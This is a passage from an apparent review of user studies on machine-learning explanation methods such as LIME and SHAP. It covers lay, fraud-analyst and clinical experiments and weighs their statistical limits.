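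LIME's best-known experiment involved 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same ten with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Seeing the pictures a second time might account for a little of the change. A more serious problem is that the students judged only a bad classifier. The experiment needed a sound one as well, because explanations that made people distrust every model would have produced the same fall in trust.

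### Matching the credit that people assign

Lundberg and Lee had people write explanations instead of using them. They told 30 Mechanical Turk workers that a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The workers then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 workers read about three men who together won a dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the workers divided the 5 dollars among them.

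SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, and it gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The two best men split the credit for the first 4 dollars equally, and the best one gets all the credit for the last dollar. Lundberg and Lee compared these scores with the workers' most common answers and found that SHAP matched them much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT did.

Lundberg and colleagues extended the test in *Explainable AI for Trees*, with 33 workers and four small decision trees. Each tree calculated a sickness score from fever and cough and ignored a third symptom, headache. The workers divided the scores of three patients per tree among the symptoms, which gave 12 consensus answers. Every method based on Shapley values matched all 12. The Saabas method, an older shortcut, missed several. It credits each feature with the change in expected output when the tree checks that feature.

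In one of the trees, each symptom adds 2 points and having both adds another 6, so a patient with both scores 10. If everyone in the background data is healthy, SHAP gives each symptom 5. The Saabas method gives 2 to whichever symptom the tree checks first and 8 to the other, which few people would think fair. But SHAP's success depends on the healthy background. On the hospital ward described earlier, where half the people have a fever and half have a cough, SHAP would give each symptom only 3.25, because it would divide only the 6.5 points between the patient's score and the average of 3.5. People asked to divide 10 points would be unlikely to give that answer.

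Lundberg and Lee state the assumption behind these tests, which is that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. That makes the tests a reasonable measure of plausibility. But the workers understood the models because someone had told them the rules, whereas a loan officer needs an explanation precisely because the rules are unknown. Consider three models that all return 10 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for a healthy one:

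| Model | SHAP scores for fever and cough | Output if the cough clears up |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 for each symptom | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Returns 10 for either symptom or both | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Adds 2 for each symptom and 6 more for both | 5 and 5 | 2 |

Anyone who knows the rule can agree that an even split is fair in all three cases. But someone who sees only the attribution scores can't tell which model produced them, so they can't predict what will happen to the patient's score. To find out whether the attribution scores help, researchers have to show them to people who don't know the rule.

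### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Their design corrected two faults in earlier simulation experiments. LIME's display includes its estimate of the model's output, so participants who see an explanation of the case they are predicting can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested participants on another. Also, if a model is usually right, participants can do well by guessing the truth and ignoring the model. On the study's census income data, that strategy would succeed about 83 percent of the time, so the researchers chose test cases on which the model was right only half the time.

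Their forward simulation test had four stages:

1. Study 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for new cases.
3. Study the same 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the output for the same new cases again.

They also ran a counterfactual simulation test, with the kind of question asked about the three sickness models. Participants saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for a slightly altered version, once without an explanation of the original case and once with one.

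The table combines both tests and shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and participants' average rating of each kind of explanation on a scale of 1 to 7. Before seeing explanations, participants were right about 71 percent of the time on the census data and 63 percent on film reviews.

| Explanation | Change, census data | Rating, census data | Change, film reviews | Rating, film reviews |
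|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | 5.4 | +1.0 | 4.8 |
| Anchor (conditions that nearly guarantee the output) | +5.0 | 5.0 | +1.7 | 3.9 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +1.7 | 4.2 | +3.7 | 4.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that reverse the output) | +5.3 | 4.6 | −1.9 | 3.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | 5.1 | +3.8 | 4.5 |

Only LIME's gain on the census data was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, since people who saw the combined explanations had the same practice and hardly improved. Chance is harder to rule out, because the table has ten comparisons and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, while LIME's was 0.014. The experiment also does not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The two gains differ by about 10 points, but the uncertainty in that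 difference is roughly 13 points either way.

One film review suggests how LIME can fail on text. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. LIME gave tiny weights to five of the sentence's words and attributed most of the prediction to the constant in its linear model. When Hase and Bansal changed three of those five words, the prediction became negative. Nothing in LIME's weights suggested this change. Across all the explanation methods, 7 of 13 participants answered correctly, which is close to chance.

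*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP. The 46 participants worked in machine learning or related fields, although 34 had no experience with explanation methods. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a pilot, participants had relied on their own knowledge of things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. Participants studied explanations of the model's decisions on three homes, then answered questions about how the features would affect its decision on a new one.

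For a home that the model classified confidently, the SHAP group scored higher on average than the LIME group, 8.18 to 5.42. For a home near the boundary between two classes, the SHAP group's average fell to 5.55, while the LIME group's stayed about the same, at 6.0. This would matter to a bank because borderline applicants are the most likely to need a human decision. But the finding rests on one home of each kind, and every participant saw the confident case first. The SHAP charts may also partly explain the drop. Their scale changed between homes, so a small contribution could appear as a long bar, and several participants said this had misled them.

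Participants then predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. The LIME group was right in 20 of 48 attempts and the SHAP group in 15 of 44. Random guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time. After participants had also seen explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactual cases, correct predictions for the same two homes rose to 31 of 48 and 23 of 44. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, but there was no group without explanations to compare against.

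### A placebo for explanations

Researchers show a control group placebo explanations, which are random or irrelevant scores in the usual format. This separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all. Drug trials use placebos for the same reason, because a patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a larger version of LIME's classifier experiment. Each of 796 Mechanical Turk workers made ten choices between two models that predicted the price of an Airbnb listing in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. The workers saw bar charts of feature scores and picked the model they thought would do better. The scores came from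 SHAP, from the coefficients of two simple regression models, or from a random number generator. Half the workers saw models with 19 numerical features (the dense data), and the other half saw models with eight extra features, most of them categorical (the sparse data). The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 |
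| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Workers who saw random scores on the sparse data were right 60 percent of the time, although those scores contained no information about the models. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these workers relied on each model's error on the listing, which was also on the screen, even though the instructions warned against this. Choosing the model with the smaller error gave the right answer for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, and the placebo groups' scores were almost exactly the same.

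Compared with random scores, SHAP's gain is 9 points on the sparse data and 3 on the dense. Without this placebo, its 69.5 percent would look like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing. Each group made about 1,000 choices, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. A 9-point difference probably isn't, but all the choices concerned the same ten listings, which varied greatly in difficulty, so a different ten might have given a noticeably different result.

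An explanation can also be worse than a random one. On the sparse data, workers who saw ridge regression coefficients were 13 percentage points less accurate than those who saw random scores, though on the dense data ridge had the best result. LIME's original experiment had no random-score control, so factors other than LIME may have contributed to its success rate.

### Catching the model's mistakes

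In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps people notice when a model is wrong. In alert processing, a person reviews cases that a model has flagged and decides which are false alarms, as fraud analysts do with suspicious payments.

The participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning. In the main test, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a model had flagged as high earners. For each person, they answered once after seeing five facts and the model's confidence, and again after seeing the SHAP scores. Accuracy was 59 percent before they saw the scores and 61 percent after. Because a small sample can hide a real effect, Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. However, students may have been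 reluctant to revise an answer they had just given, which would make SHAP look less useful than it is.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Fifty-seven participants, mostly graduate students, judged whether a model's predictions about school mathematics grades were right. Each participant saw SHAP scores for some pupils but not for others. Again there was no significant difference, but this time the estimate was very imprecise. The data were compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer and with SHAP multiplying them by 2.6, so the result is weak evidence either way.

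SHAP did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP scores mentioned absences, compared with 11 of 29 with them. For another, 1 of 28 participants without the scores mentioned paid mathematics classes, compared with 4 of 16 with them, though SHAP gave that feature a score of only −0.01. The lack of a clear gain in accuracy isn't surprising. SHAP scores divide up the model's confidence, which participants could already see, and contain no separate evidence about whether that confidence is justified. People can use them to spot a mistake only if they know enough to recognise a bad reason.

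Explanations can persuade people without helping them to judge. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether each of 15 university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, the odds that participants changed their minds were 6.5 times as high with a written account of SHAP scores as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a SHAP bar chart.

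These ratios are uncertain, partly because their confidence intervals are wide. Some of the difference could also come from the AI's suggestions. Spillner and colleagues fixed these in advance for the participants without explanations, who took part in an earlier round, whereas the later SHAP groups received suggestions from a real model.

The figures within the SHAP text group don't depend on that comparison. Participants with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those with experience switched 51 and 37 percent of the time, so they were more selective but rejected about half of the good advice. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent on the first choice to 72.3 percent on the final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 percent, so people who always copied it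 would have done slightly better.

Many participants barely looked at the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them, and 87 percent of the participants shown it failed to follow it. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participants' first choice, which was also correct, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Agreement roughly halved the time people spent on their final decision.

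### The most an explanation could add

When an explanation makes no difference, the explanation may be poor, or there may have been nothing to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out how much improvement is possible before running the experiment. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the facts of a case relate to the outcome. Write $u(a,s)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the true state is $s$, and $x$ for the facts of the case. The best average payoffs without the facts and with them are

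$$R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)],\qquad R_X=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)\mid x]\Bigr]$$

Suppose 80 percent of a bank's applicants would repay, and an officer gets 1 point for each right decision. Approving everyone earns 0.80 points on average, so $R_\varnothing$ is 0.80. Now suppose the forms divide applicants into a large group, with 80 percent of applicants, in which 90 percent would repay, and a small group in which 40 percent would. The best policy is to approve the large group and refuse the small one. It is right 90 percent of the time for the large group and 60 percent for the small one, so $R_X$ is 0.84.

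If the officers know only what is on the form, no explanation could raise their score above 0.84. LIME and SHAP scores come from the form and the model, so they contain no information about the applicant that the form lacks. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from such explanations. They can still help real people, who don't make full use of the facts they have. If officers already score 0.82, an explanation could add at most 2 points, which only a very large experiment could detect. If they score 0.76, they could gain 8 points, but they could gain half of that by approving everyone.

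Guo and colleagues also measure how much useful information people's unaided decisions already contain. Their measure, $R_{A^H}$, is the payoff the ideal decision-maker would get if given those decisions instead of the facts. The difference $R_X-R_{A^H}$ is the value of the information that an explanation could still help people use. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot in which nobody sees an explanation. If people know things that aren't in the data, such as how an applicant behaved at an interview, the limit has to include that knowledge.

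Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in Lai and Tan (2019), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without help, people achieved at most about a fifth of the possible gain over guessing, which left plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so highlighting the influential words rather than random ones may have added about 3 points or nothing. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

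This is only indirect evidence about LIME. Guo and colleagues call the highlights LIME's in their main text, but according to their appendix, the data didn't include the original highlights, so they reconstructed them from the word weights of a simpler classifier. The reconstruction affects their estimates of how much information the highlights contained, but not the change in accuracy, which comes from Lai and Tan's participants.

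The same analysis gave a different result for a second experiment, in which participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive. People can already tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that their unaided decisions lacked. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment began.

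These limits are estimates. Guo and colleagues calculate them by sorting hotel reviews into clusters and checking the result on reviews they had set aside. A calculation that treated each review separately would put $R_X$ at 100 percent, because every review is unique and its text would perfectly predict its own label. Clustering discards some of the detail, so a person who reads the full text could in principle beat the estimated limit.

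### What predictions and ratings leave out

Predicting a model's output and making a good decision with its help are different skills. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results on proxy tasks, such as predicting an AI's answer, did not predict results on real decisions. An officer who could predict every output of the bank's model, including its mistakes, but always followed its advice would be no more accurate than the model alone. To improve on it, the officer would have to know which outputs were wrong. Forward simulation is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps people understand a model. It is also direct evidence of usefulness when prediction is the real task, as it is for an adviser who tells customers whether the bank is likely to accept them.

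Participants' ratings of explanations are a less direct measure of performance. Buçinca and colleagues found that subjective judgements did not predict participants' performance, even on the same decisions. Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship but couldn't rule out a modest one. A one-point higher rating was associated with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On film reviews, LIME received the highest rating but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

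People also misjudge how well they have understood. When Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of the two homes had been harder, 15 said the borderline home was easier than the confident case, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about the borderline home correctly. SHAP users who felt sure of their answers tended to be right, while LIME users' confidence had no clear relationship to their scores.

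Asking people what they think is still a good way to find faults in a display. Jalali and colleagues learned from interviews that SHAP's changing scales misled people. LIME's ranges also confused them, because one home's explanation might give F1 as below 0.26 and another's as between 0.26 and 0.36, even though the model had put both homes in the same class. A developer could fix either problem without changing the attribution scores.

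## Experiments with professionals

Professionals know their subject and see the same kinds of case every day, so they may use explanations differently from lay participants. Fraud analysts work much like the bank's loan officers. A model scores each online order for fraud risk, software approves or declines the clear cases, and the analysts decide the rest. The same three analysts took part in two experiments on LIME and SHAP, which led to different conclusions.

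### The 2021 fraud experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts judged 1,300 real orders that were hard for an online retailer's model to classify, half of them fraudulent. They judged 200 orders from the details alone, such as addresses and payment history, and another 200 with the model's risk score added. They then judged 300 orders with the score and a LIME explanation, 300 with the score and SHAP, and 300 with the score and TreeInterpreter, software for the Saabas method. Every explanation showed the six features with the largest scores, in red if they raised the risk of fraud and in green if they lowered it.

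| Information shown | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Legitimate orders declined (%) | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

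The analysts were faster with the score but less accurate. Their accuracy was 51 percent, hardly better than chance, since half the orders were fraudulent. Accuracy was higher with each of the three kinds of explanation than with the score alone, but still lower than without the model. The gains over the score alone weren't statistically significant. SHAP's gain was 8.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

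The results also offer some evidence on how much agreement between methods matters to users. On average, LIME and SHAP shared only 41 percent of the features they displayed. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in nearly 90 percent of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two methods, but they were only about one percentage point less accurate with it than with SHAP. With 300 orders for each method, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 5 points, so agreement with SHAP may still affect decisions.

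### Counting mistakes in money

A retailer loses far more by sending goods to a thief than by annoying a customer, but accuracy counts both mistakes equally. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) ran a new version of the experiment with a measure based on these costs, which they call percent dollar regret. It is the share of the revenue that perfect decisions would earn that the retailer loses through wrong ones.

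A longer version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), gives the estimates behind the measure, which came from sales data and conversations with the analysts. For an order of $100 they are:

- Approving a legitimate order is worth $400, made up of the sale and about $300 in future purchases.
- Declining a legitimate order costs $80. Half of these customers don't try again with another card, which costs $50 on average, and a tenth never come back, which costs $30.
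- Approving a fraudulent order costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.
- Declining a fraudulent order costs nothing.

Write $B$ for the total value of the legitimate orders that the analysts declined, $F$ for the total value of the frauds they approved, and $L$ for the total value of all the legitimate orders. Then

$$\text{percent dollar regret}=100\times\frac{0.8\,B+3\,F}{4\,L}$$

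Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders of $100 each, one of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth $3,600. A single mistake lowers accuracy to 90 percent, but the regret is 2.2 percent if the mistake is declining a legitimate order and 8.3 percent if it is approving the fraudulent one.

### The 2024 fraud experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues also made the task more like the analysts' normal work. They kept the real fraud rate for orders under review, 15 percent, and let analysts escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague. They assumed the colleague would always decide correctly but take ten minutes. Each condition had 500 orders that the analysts had not seen before. Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features from the model, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on an order's time stamp or the last two digits of an IP address.

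| Information shown | Regret (%) | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Orders escalated (%) | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 | 57.7 |
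| Score and random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 | 62.2 |

This time accuracy was nearly 6 points higher with the score than without it, but regret barely changed. With the score, the analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught no more fraud, and declining a legitimate order is the cheaper mistake. Accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who approved every order would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

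None of the explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter also did not lead to clearly better decisions than random features. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per decision with SHAP than with the score alone, and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, including the ten minutes added for each escalated order. They escalated one more order in every hundred with SHAP, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 seconds, and they spent the other 10 on the order itself.

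The finding of no gain is imprecise because only about 75 of the 500 orders in each condition were fraudulent. The share of frauds caught was 11 percentage points lower with SHAP than with the score alone, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. SHAP may therefore have done serious harm, or it may have brought a benefit of a few points that the experiment was too small to detect. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried many other values for the costs in their regret measure, and none produced a significant difference between conditions.

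The analysts' opinions changed more than their decisions. With the score alone, they said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions. This rose to 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME, though the rise for SHAP was not significant. They also rated the available information more highly with the real explanations, and much lower with the placebos. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a nonsensical one, but this didn't help them catch fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model uses the same signs of fraud as the analysts do, in which case neither the score nor an explanation would give them new information.

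### Why the two experiments differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the 2021 experiment's artificial fraud rate and its use of accuracy as the metric. They also describe that experiment's gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it wasn't. So the experiments agree on the central question, since neither found a significant improvement over the score alone.

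Where they disagree is on the effect of the score. The rates in the 2021 table make it possible to work out what accuracy would have been with 15 percent fraud:

| Information shown | 2021 accuracy, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order details | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Details and score | 72.1 | 82.2 |
| Score and SHAP | 79.5 | 81.9 |

The results for the order details and for SHAP changed little, but the score-alone result changed a lot. Most of the apparent benefit of explanations in 2021 therefore came from an unusually bad result in the score-alone condition, which was the baseline. That result is based on 200 orders, so chance may explain part of it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud might have done badly on a sample that was half fraudulent, but this should have affected the other conditions too.

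Both experiments used the only three analysts available. In interviews after the 2024 experiment, one said that explanations could point to details worth a closer look. Another stopped using any explanation that didn't make sense, and so worked faster. The third read each one carefully and checked it against the order. Each analyst supplied a third of the data, so one person's habits could affect the results, and a larger team might have used the explanations differently. The statistical analysis allowed for some analysts being slower than others, but it couldn't show how other analysts would behave.

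The order of the conditions was also fixed. Analysts saw the order details first, then the score, then the explanations, and in 2024 SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos last. If the analysts improved with practice, the later conditions would have had an advantage, which makes the lack of any gain from explanations more convincing. Fatigue would have put the later conditions at a disadvantage. Amarasinghe and colleagues think practice may explain why analysts were 11 seconds faster with random features than with SHAP, since by then they could have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. But SHAP's higher escalation rate accounts for the whole difference. Without the ten minutes added for each escalation, an order took about 48 seconds with SHAP and 49 with random features.

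The analysts received no feedback on their decisions, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth using. They also saw only borderline orders, where the model was least certain, and explanations might be more useful for other orders. Even so, the 2024 experiment seriously weakens the argument that agreement with SHAP validates an explainer, because a fast explainer that copied SHAP perfectly would have helped these analysts no more than a list of random features. Other researchers have since simulated this experiment, and a 2026 fraud study compared eight versions of SHAP.

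### Separating the explanation from the prediction

The fraud experiments could isolate the effect of explanations because they included a condition that showed only the score. Many experiments with doctors lack this condition. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) tested Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood oxygen may fall too low and uses SHAP to explain why. Five anaesthetists judged the risk from records of past operations, with and without the system. According to the Brotman Baty Institute's *Univ. of Washington researchers unveil Prescience*, the doctors' ability to identify patients at risk improved by 16 percent before surgery and 12 percent during it.

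Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the doctors always saw the prediction and its explanation together. The improvement is good evidence for the whole system, but all of it could have come from the prediction. In the 2024 fraud results, analysts were 5 points more accurate with the score and SHAP than with the order details alone. Without a score-only condition, that gain would have wrongly appeared to come from SHAP.

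The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons that measured the effect of an AI's prediction with and without an explanation. The surgeons' diagnostic accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap from the gradient method SmoothGrad. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31 percent were changes for the worse.

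*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results for SHAP. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, predicted whether immunotherapy would shrink a patient's lung cancer or at least keep it stable. Each physician judged ten patients from their records, then judged them again with a model's prediction and SHAP charts. Accuracy rose from 57 to 65 percent, and physicians recognised 87 percent of the patients who would benefit, up from 72 percent.

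The gain was statistically significant, but the treatment had worked for 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who always answered "yes" would also have been right 65 percent of the time. The published figures imply that, before seeing the tool, physicians answered "yes" for 72 percent of the patients who benefited and about 71 percent of those who didn't, so they could hardly tell the two groups apart. With the tool, they answered "yes" for 87 and about 76 percent, respectively. They had become slightly better at telling the groups apart, and also more likely to answer "yes" for both. As in the anaesthesia study, no group saw the prediction without SHAP. Physicians also had a second look at each patient, which might have helped a little by itself.

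### Accepting advice and making better decisions

The same physicians followed most of the model's suggestions, whether correct or incorrect. They adopted 74.5 percent of the correct ones, but specialists also followed 72.2 percent of the incorrect ones, and non-specialists followed 63.6 percent. Agreement between specialists and non-specialists rose sharply once both had seen the tool, but following the same advice would raise agreement even if the advice was wrong.

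Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far someone's estimate moves toward it. If a doctor first puts a patient's chance of survival at 40 percent, hears that a model puts it at 80 and settles on 54, the advice has a weight of 14/40, or 0.35. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor accepted it completely. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the survival of 59 critically ill patients with advice from one of two AI systems, only one of which explained its estimate. The average weight was 0.35 without explanations and 0.31 with them. Physicians did not give the advice more weight when it was explained, unlike the lay participants to whom Spillner and colleagues showed SHAP displays. Whether a higher weight is better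 depends on whether the advice was right.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that dermatologists made better diagnoses with the AI's prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. The 76 participants had an average accuracy of 79.9 percent with the prediction alone and 82.7 percent with the explanation added. Accuracy here is the average of the scores on patients with and without melanoma, so dermatologists couldn't raise it by always giving the more common answer. The gain was small but statistically significant, although only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The result is weaker evidence for SHAP, because the designers made these explanations resemble a dermatologist's reasoning.

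Several clinical studies of SHAP measured only preferences or ratings. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) comes close to directly testing what SHAP adds to a risk score and what further explanation adds to SHAP. In the study, 14 clinicians, all with less than five years of clinical experience, looked at three cases of maternal health risk. They saw each case with a risk score alone, a score with SHAP, and a combination of SHAP and a rule-based explanation. They chose the combination in 30 of 42 responses, SHAP in 10 and the score alone in 2. Preferences were more evenly split in the most complex case, where eight chose the combination and six chose SHAP. The experiment shows that these clinicians liked having more explanation, but not whether it would have made their risk assessments more accurate.

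Written explanations of SHAP scores have a similar problem. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports in which a language model described SHAP scores for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists did not make diagnoses with and without the reports, so the study could only detect greater trust. The value of that trust depends on how often the predictions are right and whether doctors can spot the wrong ones.

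Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate: feature attributions from Integrated Gradients, changes that would have lowered the prediction, and rules sufficient for the prediction. The clinicians said the attributions did the most to increase their trust in the model and their understanding of it. They also ranked the five features they considered most important before and after each explanation, so the study could measure some influence on their thinking. But the model had rated all five patients as high-risk, and a medical expert had checked that they looked high-risk. Greater trust was therefore appropriate in every case, and the study couldn't show whether attributions would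 also have increased trust in a false alarm.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), health professionals rated a model's recommendation with and without an explanation. The explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, trust or understanding. Between 57 and 74 percent had already responded positively to questions about the recommendation alone, which left less room for improvement.

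### Reading the charts correctly

Accurate SHAP scores don't help people who misread them, and even people with technical training can misread them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether two tools would help data scientists notice common problems in building and evaluating models. They watched 11 data scientists use the tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was the SHAP software package. The other displayed generalized additive models, which people can read directly because these models give each feature its own curve and add up the results. Instead of reliably noticing the problems, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and misread their output.

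The bank's loan officers would probably have less training in statistics than these participants, and doctors are in a similar position. A 2022 survey, *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, tested a tool for patients with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. It concluded that clinicians might not understand SHAP values well enough without an explanation in words. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), most cardiovascular clinicians considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview. Eight wanted to combine it with other kinds of explanation, such as examples of how a patient's predicted risk would change if a measurement were different. One suggested showing SHAP by default and these examples on request.

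Whether an explanation is presented as text or a chart may matter more than which attribution method produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, in experiments with members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. When the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 in text and SHAP in a chart, which suggests that people preferred text. These findings come from participants' own ratings rather than tests of understanding.

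## Whether computed scores or simulated users predict human results

Moshkovitz and colleagues proposed that a computed score should replace human participants only after researchers have checked that it predicts how well people do a particular task. Several groups have measured computed scores and human results on the same explanations, so their experiments show how such a check might turn out. Others have trained machine-learning models to take the participants' place. Either substitute would save the bank much of the cost of testing its explainer on loan officers, provided it led to the same conclusion as a study with the officers would.

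### Early comparisons on images

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 lay people images with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from one of two image attribution methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. They then correlated participants' accuracy with three standard heatmap scores, using 150 correctly labelled images from each of two collections. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero.

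All three scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. The box marks what the classifier should have relied on, so the scores are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

Heatmaps also made little difference to participants' accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, people were right 72.4 percent of the time without a heatmap, 72.6 percent with GradCAM, and 72.1 percent with a map from software that finds the main object in any picture and has no access to the classifier. Differences this small left little for any score to predict. Nguyen and colleagues had also tried SHAP in a pilot but dropped it because its heatmaps were too noisy for people to use.

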